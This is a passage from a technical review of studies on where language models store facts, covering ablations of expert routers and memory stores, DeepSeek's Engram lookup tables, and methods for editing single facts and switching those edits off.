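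The router has 98,304 parameters, about 0.15% as many as the store, yet zeroing it does as much harm as zeroing all the experts. Zeroing the router gives every expert the same score, so the choice of experts no longer depends on the question, even though every value row is intact. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, this is like damaging the keys and leaving the cities in place.

Niu concludes that facts may reside in the experts and become inaccessible when the address path fails. This fits the design, but the recall figures alone cannot establish it, because 2.0% and 1.3% are nearly the same. Zeroing attention also destroys recall, presumably because information about which entity the question concerns no longer reaches the last token.

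Suppression leaves 33% of recall and zeroing the experts leaves 2%, although these two ways of removing the contents should have the same effect. If all the experts are zero, any mixture the router makes of their outputs is also zero. The next pass therefore receives h + 0 under either intervention, just as a slot returns zero under either a write mask or a read mask. The standard deviations across runs are 12 points for suppression and 0.8 points for zeroing, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

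Niu does not treat the two remaining levels of recall as the same quantity, noting that suppression acts after the memory module, while the expert lesion leaves the router in place. This difference between the procedures does not explain the results, because after the lesion the router can select only zeros and so passes nothing on.

One possible cause is a constant term that the expert lesion left intact. The experts would then add a fixed vector, unrelated to the question, at each of the three reads, and this misleading input could do more harm than no input. Niu's formula for an expert contains no such term, but the published formula may simplify the code. Or one of the two interventions may have covered more reads or more parameters than its description implies. Recording the memory's output under the expert lesion would settle the matter. If the output is zero at every read, the two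 experiments should give the same recall, and one of the reported numbers needs correcting. If it is not zero, the 2% partly measures the effect of bad input.

### Partial damage

Niu also deleted random fractions of the expert parameters, using three random selections for each fraction in each of the five runs.

| Expert parameters deleted | Recall | Two-step accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99.8 | 80.7 |
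| 25% | 99.7 | 52.4 |
| 50% | 79.1 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 11.6 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Removing a quarter of the parameters leaves the model able to reproduce nearly every fact, but it loses about a third of its ability to combine them. Removing half of them leaves it able to reproduce four facts in five and combine almost none.

A two-step question needs two lookups, which explains only part of the extra loss. If each lookup succeeded independently at the measured rate of recall, two-step accuracy after 50% deletion would be about 0.791 × 0.791 × 80.7%, or 50%, but Niu measured 2%. After 25% deletion, the same calculation gives 80%, compared with a measured 52%.

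A better explanation may be that the two-step question requires a more accurate internal vector for Norco. To answer "Dana, employer", the model only has to rank Norco above every other entity at the end. For the two-step question, it has to use the vector as its next query, and a distorted vector might select the wrong expert or the wrong rows even if it still ranks Norco first. Niu did not test this directly.

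The two measures also differ in difficulty, which exaggerates the contrast. The one-step questions appeared word for word in training, while the two-step questions are new combinations that even the intact model gets wrong 19% of the time. It would have been useful to include accuracy on two-step questions from the training set as a third column. The size of the loss at 25% is also uncertain. An appendix reports that deleting about 16 million expert parameters, also roughly a quarter of the store, cut two-step accuracy to 26% with recall at 98%. Both sets of figures still show that recall withstands deletion better than composition does.

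For comparison, Niu deleted random parameters from the plain model. Removing 12.8 million of them cut recall to 37%, whereas removing about 16 million from the combined model's experts had barely reduced its recall. Niu treats this only as a check on sensitivity. The parameters deleted from the plain model included those used for attention and every other computation, so the comparison cannot show how widely facts are spread in either model.

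### Suppressing one expert

Removing the whole store gives no information about individual facts. For about 100 facts per run, Niu identified the expert to which the router gave the most weight when the model answered the one-step question. This dominant expert received 93% to 98% of the weight on average, depending on the run. Niu suppressed it in two ways and ran two controls.

| Suppressed part | Mean recall | Range over five runs |
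|---|---:|---:|
| Dominant expert, first read only | 80.8 | 38.0–93.9 |
| Dominant expert, every read | 16.9 | 2.0–46.0 |
| A different expert | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A random site outside the memory | 98.8 | 98.0–100.0 |

Suppression at the first read does much less harm because the model reads the same store again after the second and third passes, and a later read can still supply the fact. Intervening at only one read can therefore underestimate how much the answer depends on the store. Later reads do not compensate equally well in all the models, since one run fell to 38%.

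The wrong-expert control is weaker than it looks because suppressing a different expert often removes nothing the model needed to answer the question. The router runs only two experts per token and gives nearly all the weight to one of them. A stricter control would suppress an equally active expert that is dominant for another fact, then test the model on both facts.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used a control of this kind in two large pretrained models, whose experts sit in separate layers instead of one shared store. They asked each question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that were more active in languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They then switched off these experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, this was an average of 20 out of 5,760 experts per question.

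Switching off the experts found for a question made GLM-4.5-Air lose 48% of the answers it had previously got right. It lost only 7.3% with the experts for a different question switched off, and 5.0% with the same number of random experts switched off. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three figures were 35.5%, 7.4% and 4.4%. The selected experts were therefore specific to their questions, but more than half of the answers survived without them. Switching experts off sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that the models can reach the same fact by other routes.

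Their method works only for facts that a model can recall in some languages but not in others, and such facts may be unusually fragile. They also caution that an expert may be needed to retrieve a fact even if it doesn't store it. When they made the router favour the selected experts, answers did not improve. Niu's small model comes much closer to one expert per fact, but it was trained on few kinds of knowledge and its store was designed to be divisible.

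### Using the same location twice

Niu next examined whether two-step questions use the same stored facts as one-step questions or separate copies. For every fact tested in all five runs, the dominant expert on the first read of a one-step question was also dominant on the second read of a two-step question that used the fact as its second step. The shared memory thus removes the need for the second copy that Wang and colleagues found in an ordinary transformer.

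To test whether the bridge entity controls the answer, Niu took pairs of two-step questions with the same second relation but different bridges. Suppose another company, Velto, has its head office in Quito. Replacing the internal vector for Norco with the one for Velto should change the answer from Turin to Quito. Across the five runs, 92% to 99.5% of such replacements produced the other question's answer.

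This mechanism does not require a separate memory. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, found it in the looped models released by Kohli and colleagues, which have no such memory. They replaced the part of a vector from which a probe could decode the current entity, and the model's later entities and final answer changed to match. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity through a different relation, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases, so the answer depended on the entity and not on how the model had reached it.

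### Changing one fact

If answering a two-step question uses the same location that stores the one-step fact, changing the fact there should change both answers. Suppose Niu's edit changes Dana's employer from Norco to Velto. The direct edit succeeds if "Dana, employer" now gives Velto. It propagates if the answer to "Dana, employer, head office" also changes, from Turin to Quito. Any other new answer, such as Lagos, shows that the edit disrupted the old answer but the model did not use the new fact.

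The edit is a simplified relative of ROME. Each entity has a vector u that the model uses to score it as an answer, so the direction from the old answer to the new one is

d = (u(Velto) − u(Norco)) / ‖u(Velto) − u(Norco)‖

The method finds the value row that is most active when the dominant expert processes Dana's question. It adds α·d to that row, or subtracts it if the row's activity is negative. Niu raised α, which sets the strength of the edit, until the direct answer changed.

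In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of an expert's output scores Norco and the second scores Velto. Dana's question activates one row, (0.6, 0.1), at a strength of 3, and all the other rows together contribute (0.1, 0.2). The expert returns (1.9, 0.5), so Norco has the higher score. The direction d is (−0.71, 0.71). Editing the row with α at 0.5 changes it to about (0.25, 0.45). The expert then returns about (0.85, 1.55), so Velto has the higher score.

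In the models without a memory, Niu applied the same direction d to a few columns of a feed-forward layer's output matrix. In each run, Niu tested all four models on questions from the same set of 213 to 247 facts. Niu counted propagation only where the direct edit had worked.

| Model | Direct edits that worked | Two-step answer followed | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loop and memory | 75–100% | 0.78–0.92 | 0.86 |
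| Memory only | 68–100% | 0.71–0.96 | 0.81 |
| Loop only | 100% | 0.04–0.30 | 0.13 |
| Plain | 100% | 0.00–0.03 | 0.01 |

Every run with a memory did better than every run without one. Adding a loop to the memory made no detectable difference, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected with five runs per model. The claim that a loop alone helps a little depends largely on one run at 0.30, since the other four were between 0.04 and 0.11.

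Direct edits always worked in the models without a memory but sometimes failed in those with one, so leaving out failed edits favours the memory models. Counting each failed direct edit as a failure to propagate lowers the worst run of the combined model to about 0.58 and the worst memory-only run to about 0.48, both still well above 0.30.

On a second set of facts, which the combined model had answered with high confidence, every direct edit worked and 98.9% of the two-step answers changed to match. That figure comes from favourable cases, so it is not comparable with the results for the other models.

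### Damage to facts in the same expert

With 40,000 facts and 128 experts, each expert handles about 312 facts. In the example, if a different fact activates the edited row at a strength of 0.2, its output shifts by only (−0.07, 0.07). At a strength of 2, the shift is about (−0.7, 0.7), which could easily change the answer.

Niu found that editing one row caused this kind of damage, changing between 6% and 30% of the tested facts in the same expert, depending on the run. Facts were more likely to change if their internal vectors were similar to that of the edited fact. Of the facts with a cosine similarity below 0.2, 5% changed, compared with half of those between 0.4 and 0.6.

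Testing randomly chosen facts barely detects this damage, because only one fact in 128 shares the edited expert. In the same favourable set of facts, an edit changed only about 0.1% of randomly chosen one-step answers. Average damage of 15% within the edited expert would by itself produce an overall rate of about 0.11%, so the low figure is consistent with a few dozen changed facts concentrated in that expert. On the set of facts common to all the models, the combined model's edits changed 1.5% of 50 unrelated facts, while edits to the two models without a memory changed none.

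Spreading the edit over more rows changed more of the facts that shared the expert. Editing all 320 rows changed between 78% and 92% of them, with almost no gain in direct success or propagation.

Niu also trained a version with 13 larger experts, each handling about 3,077 facts. Facts were typically spread over two experts instead of one. Direct edits worked about 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the finer store, and 78% of two-step answers changed to match the edit, compared with 86%. The share of unrelated one-step facts that changed rose from 1.5% to about 5%. Finer division made edits more precise, but even the coarse store did much better than the models without a memory.

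Gu and colleagues identify another side effect in large models with many layers of experts. An edit to one expert changes the vector that reaches later routers, which may then select different experts, so changing content can also change later addresses. If eight experts run before an edit and eight run after it, with six in both sets, the overlap is 6 out of 10 distinct experts, or 0.6. For unrelated facts this change is damage, and their method limits it by removing the parts of an edit that would affect a chosen set of prompts. For a two-step question in Niu's model, however, the edit needs to change the address, because Velto's head office may be in a different expert from Norco's.

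### The memory or the edit

Niu attributes propagation to an addressable memory, a place where an edit can change a fact and later computation will read it again. The results support this for the memory models. It is less clear why the other two models failed, because they differed from the memory models in both architecture and how they were edited.

The memory edits changed one value row in an expert that Niu had carefully located, tested by suppression and shown to be in use for both kinds of question. The direct edits changed highly active columns in a feed-forward layer, four by default, and Niu did not search the loop-only model for better places to edit. The direct edits worked, but this is poor evidence that the facts were stored in those columns. Hase and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary transformers.

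Depth matters especially for two-step questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to change the first fact of 240 two-step questions in GPT-J. The model gave the correct new answer to 28.3% of the questions after an edit at layer 5 and to 3.3% after an edit at layer 20. Late edits also generalized poorly to rephrased one-step questions, with 31.7% correct compared with 92.5% for early edits, but that difference is too small to explain the whole drop on two-step questions. An edit in a late layer can change the model's output too late, after the second lookup should have begun.

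In Niu's memory models, the edited content enters at the first read, with nine of the twelve layers still to run. If the edits to the other models took effect later, those models would be at a disadvantage unrelated to memory. This could affect even the loop-only model, whose edited weights act on every pass, because a fact may not become available until a late pass. Massoli and colleagues found such delays in looped models trained on synthetic biographies, and the delays grew with the number of people the model had to memorize.

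The content of an edit may matter as much as its location. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studied language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had learned a new fact by fine-tuning, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new country but often failed to name its head of state. Shi found that fine-tuning had taught them to say "Japan" but had not changed the internal vector for the person's country of citizenship into one that the second step, finding the head of state, could read as Japan.

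Replacing that vector with the one the original model computes when it reads about Japan raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-step questions to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the editing method. Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the two vectors together. On 213 two-step questions in a slightly different format, the edited model reached 71%, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54% for the unedited model's own facts.

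A transformer without a separate memory can therefore use an edited fact in a second step. This weakens the general conclusion that propagation depends on an addressable memory. It does not show that a single local edit could do the same, because Shi's training changed weights throughout the network. Niu's direction d targets the answer the model should give, which resembles the kind of edit that Shi found insufficient. This edit was enough in the memory models, perhaps because the backbone had learned to use whatever the memory returned as input for its next lookup.

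The plain model's near-zero score may reflect how it answers two-step questions rather than a failure to reread an edited site. Niu describes its two-step answers as memorized. If it learned "Dana, employer, head office" as a separate fact, it answers "Turin" without looking up Dana's employer, so no edit to that employer could change the answer.

Niu presents the work as a controlled study of one mechanism and does not claim that it carries over to large pretrained models. The four models in the editing comparison differ in size, and with five runs each, even perfect separation between two models gives a p-value no lower than 0.008. None of the questions has more than two steps. Niu also trained versions of the models on ordinary web text, where the combined design reached a perplexity of 21.7, compared with 21.2 for a plain transformer of similar size and 26.5 for a smaller looped model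 without a memory. The design can therefore model natural language almost as well as a plain transformer, but the editing results all come from the invented graph. Niu suggests searching the loop-only model for other edit sites and trying stronger edits there, which would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the chosen site.

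## DeepSeek's Engram: switching off a lookup table in a large model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), by Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University, describes Engram, a module that adds a lookup table to a language model. The table is much larger than Niu's store and is meant for ordinary text rather than invented facts. The last two or three tokens of the text determine which rows the model reads, whereas Niu used a learned router to choose the expert. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table in a trained model to see which abilities depended on it.

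### From the last few words to a row of the table

Suppose the model has just reached the last word of "Alexander the Great". Treating each word as one token, Engram works as follows:

1. It normalizes the tokens, so that "Apple" and "apple", which a tokenizer often numbers separately, share one number. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the sequences that end at the current token, here "the great" and "alexander the great".
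3. It applies a hash function, a fixed arithmetical rule that turns a sequence into a row number. Possible sequences far outnumber rows, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, because two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others.
4. It joins the 16 retrieved rows into one vector, e.
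5. It multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e. It then compares the key with h, the model's current internal vector, to set a gate α.
6. It adds α·v to the residual stream, before that layer's attention and experts run.

The gate is

α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d )

The number of entries in h is d, and RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its squared entries average 1. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If we ignore learned scaling factors, the expression inside σ equals √d times the cosine of the angle between h and k. In the model that Cheng and colleagues tested, d is 2,560. The gate is 0.5 when the two vectors are perpendicular. A cosine of just 0.05 raises it to 0.93, and a cosine of –0.05 lowers it to 0.07.

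The full module also mixes in gated values from a few earlier positions, although removing this step makes little difference. The model has four parallel residual streams. Each has its own gate, but they all share the same rows and values.

Each training step writes only to the table rows that the model looked up for that step's text. The gate α multiplies a row's value before it enters the stream, so it also multiplies the error signal that returns to the row through that value. The gate therefore affects both reading and writing, although the optimizer partly evens out the size of the updates.

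### Address and gate

The address depends only on the text, while the gate also depends on what the model has computed so far. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with such tables. The phrase "a good" always leads to the same rows, but the sum of the squared gates over the four streams was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason", a 57-fold difference.

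An experimenter could therefore block two parts of the read path separately. Closing the gate stops the table's contribution but leaves the address intact. Scrambling the address leaves every row unchanged but retrieves rows that belong to other sequences. The gate compares these rows with the context and may filter some out, but it cannot supply the right ones.

Setting every row to zero should have the same effect as closing every gate, just as a write mask and a read mask on a single slot are equivalent. Scrambling the address is different because the backbone still receives a vector, but it is the wrong one.

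Cheng and colleagues show gates opening at the ends of names such as "the Milky Way" and set phrases such as "By the way". However, each token has eight gates, four at each of two layers, and not all of them followed a readable pattern. The examples show the gates that best fitted the pattern.

### Setting the output to zero

The main test used Engram-27B, a 30-layer model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in tables at layers 2 and 15. Cheng and colleagues set the module's output to zero at inference and left the backbone unchanged.

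With the lookup table switched off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks. It kept the least on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without supplying a text, falling from 50.7 to about 15. On reading comprehension benchmarks, which supply a passage containing the answer, it kept 81% to 93%. The highest share was on the Chinese benchmark C3, where its score fell from 63.6 to about 59.

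Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, because guessing earns some points on C3, which is multiple-choice, but almost nothing on TriviaQA. The contrast would still be large if guessing scored 25 on C3, since the suppressed model would keep about 88% of its margin over guessing.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the module "acts as the primary repository for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge in the model's weights. They also warn that suppressing the module creates a mismatch between training and inference, because the backbone always had the table during training. They therefore focus on factual recall and reading comprehension, the two extremes, where they consider the results clearest.

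### The same number of parameters without a table

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model without a table on the same 262 billion tokens. It has the same total size as Engram-27B and uses the same number of parameters per token, but in each layer with experts, the router can choose from 72 instead of 55. A third model has 55 experts per layer, like Engram-27B, and a larger table, which brings its total to 39.5 billion parameters.

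| Benchmark | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (questions about often obscure entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Suppressing the table lowers Engram-27B's TriviaQA score by about 36 points, but the model trained with extra experts instead of a table scores only 1.9 points below the intact Engram-27B. Extra experts can therefore hold almost as much trivia as the table does. As with Niu's small models, the suppression test shows how much this particular model came to depend on its memory, but not that a model needs one to store such knowledge.

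The table also helped more with reasoning than with trivia, adding 5.0 points on BBH. That would be surprising if the table only stored facts.

### What else suppression may remove

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to the table doing work that the early layers would otherwise do. They cite an earlier study in which an ordinary model needed about six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, its internal vector for the last token still represented Wales, the country. In Cheng and colleagues' own models, the internal vectors at layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table.

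This suggests another reason for the collapse on TriviaQA. If later layers depend on the table to identify a name, suppressing it leaves them with an incomplete representation. The experts could still hold facts about Diana that the model can no longer access. The table would then act partly as an address for knowledge stored elsewhere, much like the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found. Reading comprehension could survive wherever the facts are stored, because attention can take the answer from the passage. Changing one row and checking whether one fact changes would test more directly where that fact is stored.

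The experiment also lacks an important control, since Cheng and colleagues don't report switching off a comparable share of ordinary experts. Engram-27B's table replaced 17 experts per layer, so switching off 17 of the remaining 55 would remove roughly as many parameters. If TriviaQA scores collapsed while C3 scores changed little, the original contrast would mostly show that recall from memory is easier to damage than reading. If both scores fell by similar amounts, that would strengthen the case for a special link between the table and facts.

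Removing experts with the same number of parameters would not be enough for a fair comparison, because the table contributes at every token, whereas the router uses only six of the 55 experts at a time and could choose others in place of those removed. Another control could replace the module's output at each token with its output from an unrelated text, so that the backbone still receives a vector of normal size but with the wrong content.

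An experiment on image generation shows why such controls matter. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to a model that generates images token by token. They measured quality with FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Fully closing the gate worsened FID from 4.89 to 115. But a model trained from scratch with a table of fixed random numbers had an FID only 0.10 worse than one with a learned table.

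A large loss when a table is suppressed therefore does not prove that the table needs to contain learned knowledge. Random rows still give each sequence its own label, and later layers may learn to use these labels. The gate's sensitivity to context did not seem to help either, since a constant gate of 0.10 gave a slightly better FID, 4.49, than the learned gate. Images may differ from language in both respects, and Cheng and colleagues do not report training a language model with a random table.

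### Tables in released models

DeepSeek (2026) announced DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 10 September. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists 552 billion parameters in the backbone and another 196 billion in Engram tables. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table of about 51 billion parameters at a single layer.

Chen and colleagues set every row of these tables to zero in both models.

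| Model and benchmark | Intact | Tables at zero | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, PopQA | 39.6 | 26.7 | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, TriviaQA | 75.4 | 65.7 | 87% |

With the table switched off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% for Engram-27B. The claim that the table is the main store of facts therefore does not hold for the newer model, at least for the fairly well-known facts in TriviaQA. A likely reason is that its far larger backbone has learned many common facts and depends on the table mostly for obscure ones.

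A gentler intervention gives better evidence about what the rows contain. Chen and colleagues compressed the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to about one bit per number, which makes the rows less precise without removing them. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the compressed model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. PopQA accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter, while TriviaQA accuracy did not fall.

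They also tested the row's two roles separately. Using blurred rows only for the values lowered the PopQA score by 4.0 points, which shows that precise values matter for answers about rare entities. Using them only to compute the gates caused no measurable drop, but the gates barely changed, so this does not mean that gating is unimportant. Because the backbone still receives something close to its normal input, the mismatch between training and inference is a weaker objection here than under full suppression.

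A model trained with a lookup table may not use it. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models, Praxis and Logos, whose gates closed during training. Logos has about 10 billion parameters, plus 1.77 billion in its table. After pretraining, its average gate value was at most 0.0031 at every point where the table fed into the model. Deleting the table from the finished model slightly lowered its loss on a sample of text, from 1.1844 to 1.1838. Vollmer released both models without their tables.

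Vollmer suggests that the early layers already combined neighbouring tokens and that hash collisions made the table too noisy. The gate's design may also have contributed. The gate compared the internal vector with a fixed learned vector rather than the retrieved row, so it could not let a useful row through and block a misleading one in the same context.

### Scientific reasoning

Even a table that the model uses can make its answers worse. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) attached Engram modules to two existing models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and trained them on biology and chemistry examples. In the versions compared below, training changed only the added module, so switching it off restores the original model and avoids the mismatch that complicates the test of Engram-27B.

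The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the module, averaged over three runs. The biology tasks concern laboratory protocols.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answering questions about a protocol | 46 → 53 | 60 → 60 |
| Putting all its steps in order | 22 → 22 | 39 → 43 |
| Recognizing errors in it | 56 → 56 | 60 → 61 |
| Editing a molecule as instructed | 27 → 31 | 43 → 43 |
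| Answering questions about molecular structure | 63 → 56 | 52 → 53 |

The effect depended on the task and the model. The chemistry scores varied by roughly 4 to 11 points between runs, so small changes in the last two rows mean little.

Bi and colleagues also grouped questions by how the original model struggled with them. On questions where its answers varied between runs, the memory raised biology scores by about 2 points but lowered chemistry scores by about 4. On chemistry questions where its reasoning steps had been wrong, the memory added 4.7 points. Part of that gain may be due to chance, because a model tends to do better on a second attempt at questions chosen because it failed them.

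The best layer for the module varied by task too. In one comparison on the biology tasks, the model recognized errors best with the module at layers 27 and 28, answered questions best with it at layers 15 and 16, and ordered steps best with no memory.

Bi and colleagues then built a router that switches the memory on or off before the model answers each question, based on features of the question. In every comparison shown, it beat a random router that switched the memory on equally often. However, these comparisons included the two chemistry tasks with the largest gains, and the researchers had tuned the router separately for each task and model.

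Much of the router's benefit came from preventing the memory from lowering the model's score. On protocol questions, Qwen3-8B scored 60% after ordinary fine-tuning with a small set of added weights, but only 39% when it also had the memory. The router raised the score to 61%, barely above fine-tuning alone.

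## Writing new facts into a lookup table and switching them off

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote individual facts into a lookup table, each as a few small updates. They then switched off selected updates, rather than the whole table, to see whether the new answers depended on them.

### A table at the model's input

They used LongCat-Flash-Lite, introduced in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). It has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the table. As in DeepSeek's Engram, the last few tokens determine which entries the model reads. LongCat-Flash-Lite looks up the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end at the current token. Unlike Engram's table, this one has no gate. The model averages the retrieved vectors with the token's ordinary input vector and passes the result to its first layer, so an entry contributes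 whenever its sequence appears, whatever the context.

Cai and colleagues left the trained table unchanged. For each sequence they wanted to change, they stored a separate update, which the model adds to what the table returns. Each update belongs to one exact sequence, so two edits never collide through the hash function, and removing an edit is simple.

### From a new answer to new entries

Suppose an edit should make the model answer that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English instead of French. The method has three steps:

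1. The model writes four rewordings of the prompt. An optimizer then finds one vector, δ, that makes "English" likely under all five phrasings when added to the table's output at the last token of her name. Other terms in the loss keep δ small and limit changes to what the model predicts after "Danielle Darrieux is a".
2. The method lists the entries that each phrasing reads at that token. A matrix A has one row per phrasing and one column per entry, with a 1 where the phrasing reads the entry and a 0 elsewhere.
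3. It solves for one update per entry, so that the updates each phrasing reads add up to roughly δ.

The first step closely follows ROME, with the table's output in place of a feed-forward layer's. The third step minimizes

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Row j of U is the update uⱼ for entry j, and each row of B is the change that one phrasing needs. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short sequences and for those that are common in Wikipedia, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them. With the penalties on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the solution is

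U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

If one phrasing reads a rare entry with a penalty of 0.1 and a common entry with a penalty of 1, and the required change is a single number, 1, then the updates are 0.83 for the rare entry and 0.08 for the common one. They add up to 0.92, slightly less than required, because the added penalty would outweigh the benefit of making the last part of the change.

If a second phrasing needs the same change and reads the same common entry but a different rare one, the common entry's update rises to 0.15, since it now helps both phrasings, and each rare entry's update falls to 0.77. If the second phrasing instead belongs to another fact that needs a change of –1, the opposing changes to the common entry cancel, so its update is 0 and the rare entries' updates are 0.91 and –0.91.

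The table cannot correctly store two facts that share all their entries. In a longer run of 5,000 edits, only 433 facts shared an updated entry with another fact, but they accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompt.

### Results on single facts

The main experiments made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 on CounterFact and another 2,000 on ZsRE, a set of questions with real answers. In the table below, efficacy is success on the edited prompt, generalization is success on unseen paraphrases, and specificity is performance on questions the edits should not affect. All figures are percentages.

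| Dataset and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CounterFact, no edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| CounterFact, editing experts (MoEEdit) | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| CounterFact, fine-tuning table entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| CounterFact, EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| ZsRE, no edit | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| ZsRE, editing experts (MoEEdit) | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
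| ZsRE, fine-tuning table entries | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| ZsRE, EngramEdit | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

The CounterFact test is lenient because an edit counts as a success if the new answer scores above the old one. ZsRE is stricter because the model's top prediction must match each token of the right answer.

EngramEdit's weak point is specificity on ZsRE, which fell from 41.6 to 38.3 while several other methods raised it. Cai and colleagues note that a method can also gain on this score by correcting answers that were wrong before. In a separate run, EngramEdit turned 5.3% of predictions on unrelated questions from right to wrong and 0.9% from wrong to right. It kept about 87% of the predictions that had been right. MoEEdit spoiled fewer predictions (2.3%) and corrected more (5.1%).

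On CounterFact, most of the damage to other facts came through the table. Of 17,534 unrelated prompts that the model had answered correctly before the edits, it answered 567 incorrectly afterward. Of these, 92% contained at least one updated sequence, usually one updated for some other edited fact.

The choice of which entries to edit did more to prevent this than the penalties on common entries. When Cai and colleagues removed the extra penalties for short and common sequences, specificity fell only from 85.2 to 84.7. When they also allowed updates to single tokens, it fell to 74.6.

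### Switching the new facts off

After the 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model had 9,253 updated entries. With all of them active, it preferred the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 prompts (the 2,000 edited prompts and 4,000 unseen paraphrases). Cai and colleagues then retested those 5,850 prompts with some of the updates switched off.

Switching off only the updates for the fact in question, an average of 4.7, made the model prefer the old answer on 5,228 prompts, or 89%. Switching off all 9,253 updates had nearly the same effect. The control switched off the same number of updates from other facts, chosen at random but with the same sequence lengths. No prompt went back to the old answer, and the average gap between the two answers' scores changed by only 0.0003.

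With the updates gone, the model still preferred the new answer on 622 prompts, or 10.6%. The edit probably made no difference to the preferred answer on most of them, because the model had preferred the new answer on the same share of prompts before any editing (9.5% of edited prompts and 11.2% of paraphrases).

Switching off every update restores the unedited model, apart from rounding, so the old answers had to return. The informative finding is that fewer than five updates per fact account for nearly all of the effect.

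The random control is weak evidence that these updates are special. Cai and colleagues did not match the random updates for size or for how often their sequences occur in text. A small update would matter little even if the model read it. As in Niu's wrong-expert control, many of the updates switched off were probably not in use, because they belonged to other names. The control rules out the possibility that switching off any five updates disturbs the model, but not the possibility that a different update of similar size, read at the same point in the same prompt, would matter as much. A stricter test would keep Darrieux's entries switched on but fill them with an equally large update written for another fact.

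In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) trained four small models with Engram tables, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters, and wrote invented personal facts into the tables, such as the name of a user's doctor. In one of these models, with 100 facts per user, random values in the correct rows never made the right answer the top prediction, while values optimized for all the facts together did so for 68% of them. Choosing the right rows is therefore not enough. However, the gates in Li's models may have kept out some of the random content, whereas a properly written fact raised the gate at its own phrase from about 0.02 to 0.99.

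### The edit and the original fact

The return of "French" after the update is removed shows where the edit was stored, but not where the original fact is stored, because the table's trained entries stayed active throughout. Suppose the unedited model gives "French" a score of 5 and "English" a score of 2, and the update adds 6 to "English". Removing the update makes "French" the top answer again, whether its score of 5 came from the table, the experts or both.

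A successful edit is even weaker evidence of where the old fact was stored because the table's output enters before the first layer, and everything the model computes afterwards depends on it. An update could move the vector for Darrieux's name towards the vectors for native English speakers, and the experts might then produce "English" from knowledge they already store. The optimizer could also make δ up to 32 times as long as the vector it changed, although a limit of 8 worked about as well.

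Researchers can also restore old answers in ordinary transformers, without a lookup table. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took models edited with ROME and used singular value decomposition to express the edited matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size. They then deleted the largest parts, without using the original matrix or any information about the edit. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 11 parts restored the original output in 94.5% of cases. The best results were about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) undoes chosen edits while largely keeping the others, though reversing many at once is harder.

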